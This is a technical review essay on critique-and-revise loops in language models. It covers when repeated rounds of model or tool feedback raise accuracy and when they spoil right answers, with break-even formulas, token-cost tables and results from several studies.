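# Critique and revision in language models: when repeated rounds improve the output and when they only add tokens

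## What a critique-and-revise loop is, and three views of its worth

In a critique-and-revise loop, a large language model (LLM) produces a piece of work in several passes instead of one. The model, which writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, produces a draft. The same model, another model, a piece of software or a person then comments on the draft. The model rewrites the work with the comments as input, and the cycle repeats for as many rounds as the budget allows. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys research that has tried this on arithmetic, computer code, question answering, summaries, stories and translation. In this report, the generator is the model that writes the draft and normally the revisions too, and the critic is whatever comments on the draft. A round is one critique plus the revision that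 follows it.

Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 90, and the question is how many remain. The generator sets the problem up properly, but writes 14 × 12 = 158 and concludes that 68 remain. The critic receives the question, this draft and an instruction to look for mistakes. It replies that the product should be 168, not 158, because 14 × 10 is 140 and 14 × 2 is 28. The generator receives the question, its own draft and the comment, and writes a new solution that ends in 78. Someone or something then has to decide whether to continue. If a second critique finds nothing wrong, the loop stops and 78 is the answer.

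The loop could also have failed. The critic might have approved 158, or the generator might have repeated 158 despite the critique. If the first draft had correctly given 78, the critic might have wrongly objected and the generator might have changed the answer. A loop therefore has both a recovery rate (the share of wrong drafts that a revision makes right) and a harm rate (the share of right drafts that a revision makes wrong). It is worthwhile only if it corrects more drafts than it spoils.

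It isn't obvious that critique and revision should improve an answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct one first. The usual reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, which Kamoi and colleagues identify as the hypothesis behind the simplest loops. This is plausible for the pencil problem, because the model can split 12 into 10 and 2, calculate the product again, and see that the two results disagree. We can't assume it holds for a legal essay or a proof with a subtle gap.

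### What each call reads, and what it costs

A model does not remember its previous call. In its developer guide, OpenAI describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, so a program has to resend an earlier draft for the model to see it. OpenAI can also store the conversation and attach it automatically, but it still bills all the earlier text as input.

The recipe that most later work starts from is Self-Refine, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built from one model and three prompts: one to draft, one to criticise and one to revise. Write $x$ for the question, $y_t$ for a draft, $f_t$ for the critique of it, $M$ for the model, $p$ for a prompt and $\|$ for "followed by". Then

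$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{draft}} \,\|\, x)$$

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{critique}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{revise}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, f_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, f_t)$$

The critic receives only the question and the latest draft. The revising call receives every draft and critique so far, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or when the critique contains a stop signal such as a high enough score, and the last draft is the output. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a version in which each critique includes a judgement of whether the draft is correct, and the loop ends at the first favourable judgement or when the budget runs out. A critic that gives a verdict or score that can decide whether a draft passes is called a verifier.

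For concreteness, suppose the question takes 50 tokens, every draft 200 and every critique 100, and ignore the standing instructions. Three rounds then look like this:

| Call | What the model reads | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | question | 50 | 200 |
| Critique 1 | question, latest draft | 250 | 100 |
| Revision 1 | question, one draft, one critique | 350 | 200 |
| Critique 2 | question, latest draft | 250 | 100 |
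| Revision 2 | question, two drafts, two critiques | 650 | 200 |
| Critique 3 | question, latest draft | 250 | 100 |
| Revision 3 | question, three drafts, three critiques | 950 | 200 |
| Total | | 2,750 | 1,100 |

Each round adds 300 tokens of writing, but the amount the model reads grows from 600 tokens in the first round to 900 in the second and 1,200 in the third. After ten rounds, the model would have written 3,200 tokens and read 19,550.

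The cost in money grows more slowly than this suggests. *Prompt caching*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, lists output tokens at five times the price of input tokens. At that ratio, the total cost of input doesn't overtake the total cost of output until the eighth round. Caching lowers the bill further because the provider keeps the part of a prompt it has already processed and charges a fraction of the input price to reuse it, a tenth on most Claude models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. The start of the prompt must stay identical, as it does when each round of revision only adds text at the end. Very short prompts don't qualify, so caching saves almost nothing on a sum about pencils but a great deal on a long report.

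The time a loop takes is harder to dismiss, because each round has to wait for the one before it, whereas independent attempts at the same question can all run at once, as Mirzaei (2026) points out in *Sample More, Reflect Less*.

### Who criticises, and what the critic knows

In Self-Refine, the model that generates the output also criticises it. Other loops use a second model as the critic. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Anthropic described a loop in which one copy of Claude builds a web application and another, with its own instructions, clicks through the running application as a user would and writes up what is broken. The critic can also be a tool, such as a set of software tests or a program that checks proofs, or it can be a person. Users often play this role themselves. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) counted requests for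 some kind of refinement in about 10% of roughly 159,000 logged ChatGPT queries. They separate guided refinement, where the user names what to fix, from self-refinement, where the user only asks for something better and the model has to guess what was wrong. Some automated loops also skip the written critique and just ask for an improved version.

The critic's identity matters less than whether it has information that the generator lacked. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the early literature, divides feedback into self-feedback and external feedback, and counts other trained models as external, along with tools, knowledge sources and evaluation metrics. But a second model that reads only the question and the draft adds no new fact about the pencils, only a second opinion, perhaps with different blind spots. The original model can add a new fact if it can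 use a calculator to compute 14 × 12.

The more useful distinction is between intrinsic self-correction and grounded feedback. In intrinsic self-correction, a term from Huang and colleagues, the model revises its draft without any outside evidence of whether it is right. Grounded feedback relies on a check outside the model's own judgement, such as a test run, a data query, or a source that someone has opened and read. A second model's unaided opinion falls between the two, because it comes from outside the generator but rests on no check. Even grounded feedback doesn't settle everything. A calculator can confirm that 14 × 12 is 168, but it can't show whether the problem called for multiplication.

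Kamoi and colleagues add that when a loop uses outside information, it matters whether the first draft could have used it too. If the critic can search the web and the generator could not, the revision will probably beat the draft, but the generator might have done equally well with the search results from the start. In that case, the improvement comes from the search rather than the loop. Software tests are different because they can't be run until somebody has written a program.

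### Checking inside a single answer

Many current models already do something like this before they reply. A reasoning model writes out long working before its final answer, and that working may contain a complete draft, a doubt and a correction. For example, the model might reach 68, write "wait", redo the multiplication and get 78. Training can produce this behaviour without anyone scripting it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait" during the training of an early version. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) define reflection as everything in the working after the first candidate answer.

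A visible loop differs from revision inside a single answer mostly in the access it gives outsiders. When the draft and critique are separate calls, an outsider can read the critique, replace the critic, insert a test result or keep the earlier draft. Revision inside a single answer usually allows none of this. *Reasoning models*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, says that the company does not show users the raw reasoning tokens, though it bills them as output. But the same page describes models that reason between tool calls, so a tool can still return evidence partway through an answer.

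A loop can also be built on a reasoning model, in which case this private checking happens inside every call. OpenAI says the hidden reasoning uses anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. The 200-token draft in the table could therefore have taken far more than 200 tokens to produce, so a count of the loop's tokens has to include the hidden ones.

### Other ways to spend the same tokens

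A loop can improve on its own first draft without being the best use of the money. Judging whether it is requires comparing the loop with alternatives, the cheapest of which is a single attempt with no revision.

A stronger rival is majority voting: ask the same question several times, with enough randomness in the sampling that the attempts differ, and keep the most frequent final answer. The method comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and papers usually call it self-consistency. With $m$ attempts that end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the winner is

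$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if attempt $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. If five attempts at the pencil problem give 78, 68, 78, 88 and 78, the vote returns 78, and nothing in the process had to notice that 14 × 12 is not 158. Wang and colleagues' reasoning is that correct solutions, however different their routes, tend to meet at one answer, while mistakes scatter. When most attempts share the same mistake, voting simply confirms it.

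Voting needs answers that a program can compare. Two correct solutions to a sum end in the same number, but two good summaries of a report, or two working programs, rarely match word for word, so each candidate gets one vote and none wins. For this reason, Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews several extensions of the method, including asking a model which candidate agrees best with the rest and comparing candidates by numerical measures of their meaning. These extensions require a judgement about content, which plain counting avoids.

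Best-of-N can be applied to essays as easily as to arithmetic. The generator makes N independent attempts, and a model or a scoring rule picks one. This brings back something like a critic, but one that only has to choose a good draft, not explain how to fix a bad one. Best-of-N can return only what some attempt already contains, whereas a revision can combine the sound parts of a draft with a repair that no single attempt would have produced. A revision can also inherit the draft's mistaken approach, which a fresh attempt might avoid.

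A fair comparison of these methods gives the loop and its rival the same number of tokens or the same compute. The 1,100 written tokens in the table are enough for five fresh solutions of 200 tokens each, with 100 left over. The loop's final answer should therefore be compared with the majority vote of five attempts, and not just with its own first draft. Counting the tokens read as well would favour the five attempts further, because each of them reads only the question. The comparison is less clear-cut for prose. Mirzaei notes that with no majority to take, the practical alternative to self-criticism may be as weak as picking one sample arbitrarily.

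### Why it matters for oversight, and where the views part

People increasingly rely on model critics to check work that they couldn't check alone or in the time they have. In Anthropic's application-building set-up, a model does the testing that a human tester would otherwise do, over sessions that last hours. The company has also reported that the number of code changes it merges per day grew more than tenfold, so there is much more to check, though people may still be able to check it. When a person can't judge the work, they may have only the critic's verdict to rely on. They then can't distinguish a false accept, where a verifier passes wrong work, from a correct approval, and further rounds with the same critic may only make the wrong work read better.

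There are three views of how much these loops are worth. The first, held by Madaan and colleagues, is that a model can often find and fix mistakes in a finished draft that it didn't avoid while writing, so rounds of specific criticism improve the output. The second, which Mirzaei holds for mathematics with checkable answers, is that generating more text raises accuracy by itself, and that the same number of tokens helps more when used for new attempts than for revising an old one. The third, close to what Kamoi and colleagues conclude from the literature, is that revision works dependably when the criticism includes reliable evidence from outside the model, and that a prompted model's opinion of its own work is seldom enough.

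Someone could consistently hold the second view about arithmetic and the first about prose, so much of the dispute depends on more specific questions. When a loop fails, did the critic miss the fault, or did the generator fail to fix it after the critic pointed it out? How strict should a critic be, if a lenient one lets errors through and a harsh one invents them? Does giving the critic a persona, or a kind or brutal tone, make any difference? When should the rounds stop, and is the last draft the one to keep? When is it better to change the critic, split the task, or bring in a tool or a person?

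## How repairs and damage add up over rounds

Whether a round corrects more drafts than it spoils depends partly on how many were right to begin with. Let $A$ be the share of drafts that are right before a round, $R$ the recovery rate and $H$ the harm rate. Wrong drafts are a share $1-A$ of the total, and the round repairs $R$ of them. Right drafts are a share $A$, and the round spoils $H$ of them. Accuracy therefore changes by

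$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH,$$

which is positive only while $A$ is below the break-even point

$$A^* = \frac{R}{R+H}.$$

This is arithmetic, so people who disagree about other parts of this topic can accept it. It holds for any set of answers marked right or wrong both before and after revision, but it doesn't count the tokens that revision uses.

The same calculation works for a whole loop if one compares the first draft with the final one. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), four models gave 680 answers to mathematics problems, 393 of them wrong. Self-Refine repaired 17.3% of the wrong answers and made 4.5% of the right ones wrong. The repairs added 10.0 points of accuracy and the damage removed 1.9, for a gain of 8.1. At those rates, the loop would break even at a starting accuracy of about 79%, and the models started at 42%.

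The condition is equivalent to requiring that $R/H$ exceed $A/(1-A)$. Liu and Meng state their rule for when to keep revising in this form in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*. The required ratio rises steeply as accuracy increases. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the recovery rate must be 3 times the harm rate when 75% of drafts are right, and 19 times when 95% are. At 95%, a loop that spoils more than one right answer in 19 loses accuracy even if it repairs every error.

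### Two cases from a study of 29 models

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answer benchmark questions and then revise without outside evidence. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems, BoolQ of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Two of the settings, with the break-even points worked out from Zhang's counts, look like this:

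| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right, then wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong, then right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong before and after | 708 | 227 |
| Accuracy before revision | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Break-even point | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +25.5 | −1.1 |

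The two models have equal recovery rates, and the larger one changes a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still falls because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 errors. At the larger model's starting accuracy, the smaller model's rates would have lowered accuracy by 13 points, while the larger model's rates would have raised it by 28 points from a start of 17.4%. The larger model's 1.1-point loss is small but probably not due to chance, since Zhang's 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.1.

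I would not treat the two 35% figures as equivalent, though, because BoolQ has only two answers, so a model that abandons a wrong answer automatically gets the right one. The 70B model changed its answer 35% of the time when it was wrong and 5.4% of the time when it was right, which shows some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. A model with no such ability would have $R = H$ on yes-or-no questions and a break-even point of 50%. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) notes that even with four options, a model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the rest recovers a third of its errors.

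The 17.4% may also be too low, because several models start far lower on GSM8K in Zhang's data than elsewhere. Qwen2.5-72B starts at 40.9%, whereas *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 95.7% for what appears to be the same model. Zhang's settings for one run allowed only 256 tokens per answer, so some of the low scores may reflect answers that were cut off before they were finished. If that happened to Llama-3.1-8B, part of its 25.5-point gain came from finishing answers rather than correcting them.

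Across all 82 combinations of model and benchmark, losses are about as common as gains:

| Benchmark | Settings | Lost accuracy | Unchanged | Gained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 3 | 14 |
| Total | 82 | 39 | 5 | 38 |

More than half of the losses (22 of 39) were smaller than one point, but a few were much larger. Devstral-2-123B, for example, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Either it reversed most of its right answers or many of its revisions contained no answer that the scoring program could read, and it's impossible to tell which from the accuracies alone. Starting accuracy explains only part of the pattern. On BoolQ, 27 of the 28 settings started above 80%, while on GSM8K, 18 of the 28 started below 50%. But most Corr2Cause settings also started near or above 80%, and only about a third of them lost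 accuracy.

Zhang acknowledges that the collection is mixed. In some runs the model had to give a new answer, in others a verdict of KEEP or CHANGE, and in others a long working followed by a separate request for the answer. Temperatures and token limits also differed, and the transition counts come from different summaries than the accuracies. Zhang could recheck only two of the 82 settings question by question, both on GSM8K. In one of them, OLMo-3-7B, no answer changed from right to wrong or back, because the scoring rule kept the first answer in 1,301 of 1,319 cases. In the other, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, about half of the first workings hit the token limit. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 settings, which shows that losses are common, but the fraction depends a good deal on how the runs were set up and scored. The collection includes no commercial frontier models.

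We can't analyze many published results even this far, because they report only accuracy before and after revision, not which answers changed. Reitich works through one from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Revision may have repaired none of the nine original errors and spoiled 8 right answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17, so the recovery rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

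### From one round to many

Yang and colleagues split the ability to self-correct in the same way. Their confidence level is the share of right answers that a model keeps ($1-H$), and their critique score is the share of wrong answers that it repairs ($R$). The eleven models they tested differ widely. On GSM8K, Deepseek-7B kept 95.9% of its right answers but repaired only 5.6% of its errors, while Llama3-8B kept 91.7% and repaired 44.9%.

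Suppose now that the model revises again and again, with the same two rates each time. After round $t+1$, the right answers are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

$$A_{t+1} = (1-H)A_t + R(1-A_t) = R + (1-R-H)A_t.$$

Accuracy stops moving where repairs and damage cancel, and that is the break-even point from before, so $A^* = R + (1-R-H)A^*$. Subtracting this from the line above gives

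$$A_{t+1} - A^* = (1-R-H)(A_t - A^*),$$

and after $t$ rounds

$$A_t = A^* - (1-R-H)^t\,(A^* - A_0).$$

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives that the loop converges to the break-even point wherever it starts. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by $1-R-H$, and the loop approaches the limit from below if it starts below and from above if it starts above.

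For Llama3-8B on GSM8K, the starting accuracy was 71.0%. Of those 71.0 points, 91.7% survive, which leaves 65.1. Of the 29.0 points of wrong answers, 44.9% become right, which adds 13.0. The total is 78.1%, as it has to be, since the rates come from that very round. The later rounds are forecasts:

| | Llama3-8B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 44.9% | 23.9% |
| Harm rate | 8.3% | 3.2% |
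| Start | 71.0% | 93.6% |
| After round 1 | 78.1% | 92.1% |
| After round 2 | 81.5% | 91.1% |
| After round 3 | 83.0% | 90.3% |
| Limit | 84.4% | 88.2% |
| Gap multiplied each round by | 0.468 | 0.729 |

Llama3-8B gains 7.1 points in the first round, 3.3 in the second and 1.6 in the third, which together make up about 90% of its total possible gain. Gains therefore shrink quickly even if the model revises as well in the third round as in the first. GPT-4 Turbo starts above its limit, so each round lowers its score towards that limit.

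With a harm rate of zero, the limit becomes 100% for any recovery rate above zero, and Llama3-8B would reach 95.1% after three rounds instead of 83.0%. Yang and colleagues simulated this by giving the loop a perfect verifier that locks in an answer as soon as it is right. No real critic is perfect, but the comparison shows how much accuracy an 8.3% harm rate takes away when it applies to right answers in every round. They take this as a reason to look to feedback from outside the model, and even write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction".

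### Do the rates stay constant?

That conclusion depends on the limit, which assumes that $R$ and $H$ stay the same from round to round. For a single question, this is reasonable in Yang and colleagues' set-up, which repeats the question and shows the model only its latest answer, so nothing in the input indicates the round. Self-Refine doesn't meet this condition because it resends every earlier draft and critique.

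A benchmark contains many questions, however, and its recovery rate is an average over the questions still wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 wrong drafts contain careless slips, which a revision repairs 80% of the time, and the other 50 contain deep misunderstandings, which it repairs 10% of the time. Suppose also that revision never spoils a correct answer. The first round repairs 45 drafts on average. That leaves 10 slips and 45 misunderstandings, of which the second round repairs 12.5, or 23%. The third repairs 13% of the remainder. The rate falls because most of the easy repairs happen early, not because any question becomes harder. Applying the first round's 45% rate to all three rounds would predict 83 repairs, but the total is 63.

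Yang and colleagues checked the assumption. They tracked both rates over successive rounds for Llama3-8B and found them nearly constant. They also ran five rounds with several models and datasets, sampling five responses per question, and compared the measured accuracy with the curve predicted from one round. The curves lie close together, though the comparison is by eye and covers only part of the 64 possible pairings of their eight models and eight datasets. In a third check, they forced the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B to values from 0% to 100%, and the accuracy always ended at the same value. That is good evidence that a limit exists, but this check can't detect the problem in the invented example. A mixture of easy and hard questions would also pass, because accuracy on each question approaches its own limit from any starting point.

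Elsewhere the recovery rate clearly falls. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), agents working on image tasks had succeeded in about 62% of cases after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. These are running totals, so a case that has succeeded stays counted as a success. The implied recovery rate is 21% on the second attempt, 17% on the third and about 8% on each of the fourth and fifth.

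Program repair provides the most direct evidence that the mix of questions is responsible. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, an ICML 2026 paper, tracked GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they revised failing programs in response to feedback. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed than if every first attempt had failed. The first revision accounted for 53% of the total improvement. In 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, depending on how much history the model saw, the model reproduced the same wrong program for ten attempts.

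Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, describes stronger models as making fewer but "deeper" errors. On 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right and repaired 5 of its 30 errors in one revision. GPT-3.5 got 66% right and repaired 27% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and repaired 29%. If those repair rates had held for three rounds and no repaired answer had gone wrong again, the models would have repaired 42%, 61% and 64% of their errors, in that order. With up to three rounds, Li measured 20%, 68% and 61%. The forecast was about right for the two weaker models and far too high for the strongest. This comparison is rough because the repeated revisions followed a different procedure from the single revision, and DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors. The evidence on depth is also weak, because the models classified their own errors.

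The harm rate can also change between rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) studied a loop in which the model checks its answer and stops once it approves, and found that models got steadily worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop. Selection would explain this, because a right answer is still there only if the model has already rejected it. A rising harm rate can make accuracy climb and then fall, which constant rates can't do as long as $1-R-H$ is positive. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3-8B peaked after two rounds and dipped in the third, though the dip was small enough that it might be noise, while the smaller Qwen3-4B continued to improve.

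Repair and damage rates measured on one task are a poor guide to the rates on another. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 74% of its errors on these puzzles and spoiled none of its right answers. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, the same model repaired 12% of its errors and spoiled 77% of its right answers. Its score still rose by 2.5 points, because only 11% of its initial answers were right. Many of those were presumably lucky guesses, so changing them destroyed little knowledge.

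The rates can shift even within one task if the mix of easy and hard problems changes. Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems while seeing another model's worked solution, and used the measured rates to predict accuracy on new problems. The average error was 0.8 points when the new set had the same mix of difficulty and 7.1 points when it contained only one level. Adding material to the prompt can also shift the rates. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them, or 100 when Reitich also showed it material written by a second model.

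The wording of the instruction can turn a gain into a loss. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors in its GSM8K answers, instead of just asking it the question again, the recovery rate rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but the harm rate rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. By the identity, accuracy then falls 1.9 points in the first round instead of rising 7.1, and its limit drops from 84.4% to 68.2%, below the model's initial accuracy.

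## First view: critique and revision improve the output

People who hold this view think a language model is in much the same position as a human writer. Madaan and colleagues give the example of someone who drafts an email reading "Send me the data ASAP", sees on rereading that it is rude, and rewrites it as a polite request. The writer already knew how to be polite, but the fault was easier to see once the sentence was written. The claim also covers qualities that have no right answer, since a reply in a conversation can get better without ever having been wrong. Recovery and harm rates therefore measure only part of the claimed improvement.

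### Self-Refine

Each of the three prompts in Self-Refine contains a few worked examples. Those in the critique prompt teach the model to write feedback that names the phrase at fault and proposes an action to fix it. For a program that added the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop, the feedback was that the loop was slow and that the formula $n(n+1)/2$ would be better, and the revised program used the formula. Madaan and colleagues allowed up to four rounds and tried three models on seven tasks, with these scores before and after:

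| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym for a title | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 required words | 16.0 → 39.7 | 2.75 → 33.5 | 4.4 → 61.3 |
| Making code readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
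| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The average gain over the 21 cells is about 21 points, roughly the figure later papers repeat. But the rows measure different things. Each pair in the dialogue row adds up to 100, so the numbers are evidently win rates from head-to-head comparisons, in which the revised GPT-4 replies won about three times in four. That 49-point gain is a clear win, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 solved 49 more problems in every hundred. Only the last two rows use a measure that doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, and their gains range from 0 to 8.7 points.

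GPT-4 judged much of the rest, so in the right-hand column it wrote, criticised and revised the outputs and then helped to mark them. Madaan and colleagues checked its preferences against human ones and report a correlation of 82% for sentiment, 71% for dialogue and 68% for acronyms. They made the human judgements themselves, comparing 150 pairs per task without knowing which output came from the loop. They preferred the revised version in 75% of the sentiment pairs and the original in 21%. The split was 48% to 20% for dialogue and 45% to 12% for acronyms, with no preference in the remaining pairs. It is not ideal for authors to judge their own method, even blind, but that alone is unlikely to explain margins of more than two to one.

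Did the criticism do the work, or would any second pass have helped? Madaan and colleagues reran three of the tasks with vague feedback ("Improve the efficiency of the code") and with none:

| Task and model | First draft | Revision, no feedback | Vague feedback | Specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster code, ChatGPT | 23.9 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 41.6 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
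| Sentiment, ChatGPT | 11.4 | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |

Revision without feedback accounted for a quarter of the gain on code and a bit over two fifths of the gain on acronyms. On sentiment, it did not improve on the first drafts, because the model either repeated itself or made unrelated changes. So the wording of the feedback mattered, at least for these models.

The gains also built up over rounds, at a pace that depended on the task. Averaged over the three models, the score for making code faster rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then more slowly to 28.8 by the third. The score for writing sentences with required words rose from 12.1 to 26.1, 39.6 and then 46.1. That task suits repeated revision well, because a model that has left out eight of 25 words can reread its sentence to see which are missing and add a few more each round.

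Mathematics is the exception. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's feedback, which on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good, leaving nothing to revise. The gain rose above five points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong. In one variant, where the prompts held instructions but no worked examples, revision raised the solve rate in mathematics from 22.1% to 59.0%. Much of that gain came from correcting one mistake. The model was answering with short Python programs, 71% of which lacked the line that returns the answer, and a revision could add it. Where the first program was valid, revision didn't help. I think the whole paper fits this pattern, in which revision fixes mistakes that are easy to make while writing and easy to spot on rereading.

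The mathematical result has not improved with newer models. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one round of Self-Refine on word sorting, chess puzzles, competition mathematics and the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers. Mean accuracy fell from 30% to 25% for GPT-4o-mini, from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. It rose only for GPT-4o, from 34% to 36%. DeepSeek-R1 did worst on the Game of 24, where revision corrected wrong answers on 5% of the puzzles and spoiled correct answers on 38%.

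Wan and colleagues did find a second pass that worked on the same tasks. The model restates the problem in general terms (the quantities, the rules that apply and the type of problem) instead of criticising its draft, then writes a new solution with access to both the restatement and the old draft. All four models improved, by 24 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 3 for DeepSeek-R1. Advocates of revision can cite this as a second pass that succeeded where critique failed, though those who favour fresh attempts can reply that restating the problem and writing a new solution is nearly a fresh attempt.

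Madaan and colleagues compared refinement with fresh attempts. They had ChatGPT write four independent outputs, and human judges usually preferred the refined output to all four. This is a harder test than beating the first draft, but it doesn't equalise the number of model calls, since four full rounds of refinement take nine calls and four independent outputs take four.

### Writing in someone else's style

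Later work on prose with newer models also supports this view. In *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization*, Maram, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, write reviews in the style of a particular user. Their system, PerFine, first retrieves up to four of the user's earlier reviews and four that other people wrote about the same item. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, then criticises the draft's tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and relevance, and the smaller model revises it. This repeats for five rounds. In the default version, the critic also compares each new draft with the previous one and keeps whichever sounds more like the user.

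Both models read the same earlier reviews. The critic therefore has no information that the first draft lacked, and the improvement can't be an effect of better search results, which is the confusion Kamoi and colleagues warn about. A third model, Gemma-3-27B, scored each result against the review that the user had actually written, for 2,500 users per site:

| Reviews from | First draft | Five rounds, always keeping the newest | Five rounds, keeping the better draft |
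|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.496 | 0.505 | 0.544 |
| Goodreads | 0.534 | 0.565 | 0.585 |
| Amazon | 0.525 | 0.558 | 0.588 |

With the default version, scores rose for three to five rounds and then levelled off. Maram and colleagues give the middle column too little attention. On Yelp, revision alone supplied about a fifth of the gain, and the rest came from discarding revisions that had made the review worse, so the critic was more useful for choosing between drafts than for advising on them. On the other two sites, revision alone supplied more than half of the gain.

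A better critic, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, raised the Yelp score to 0.590. But even a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved its own prose on this task. When it criticised its own drafts, all three scores ended above the first draft (0.521 on Yelp).

This evidence has two limits. First, no human read the reviews, although judges from three model families agreed that the revised ones matched the users' past writing better, by 3% to 14%. Second, the default loop used about 29,000 tokens per Yelp review, though each review was capped at 512. By my rough count, that is enough for fifteen fresh drafts, and Maram and colleagues did not test having the critic pick the best of fifteen.

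### Building applications with a separate tester

Anthropic's March 2026 report, with its separate copy of Claude as the critic (the "evaluator"), covers two experiments by one of the company's engineers.

The first task was to design web pages. Both copies received four written criteria: whether the design was coherent, original, competently executed and usable. The evaluator navigated the live page, took screenshots, scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then chose whether to refine its current direction or try a new one. The engineer ran 5 to 15 iterations per design, and the longest runs took four hours.

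His best example is a website for a Dutch art museum. The ninth version was a polished dark landing page, about what he had expected. In the tenth, the generator discarded that design and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor, paintings on the walls and doorways leading from gallery to gallery. He writes that he had not seen a leap like that from a single pass. It is an odd example of refinement, since the tenth round started again. An independent attempt might have produced the same idea, though it would not have followed nine rounds of pressure towards originality.

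The evaluator's scores generally rose over the iterations before levelling off, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, and the designs tended to grow more complicated as the generator responded to criticism. He also noticed that the first versions, before any criticism, were better than pages made without the criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from describing good design in the prompt, which takes one paragraph.

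The second experiment compared a single agent with the full system on the same request, a program for making retro video games. The full system cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's application looked right, but its games didn't respond to the player's input. The full system's games were playable, although a wall blocked the engineer's way in one level. The comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because the full system also had a planner, which expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features before building began. Part of the extra money paid for a bigger application, and part of the difference in quality may be due to the plan.

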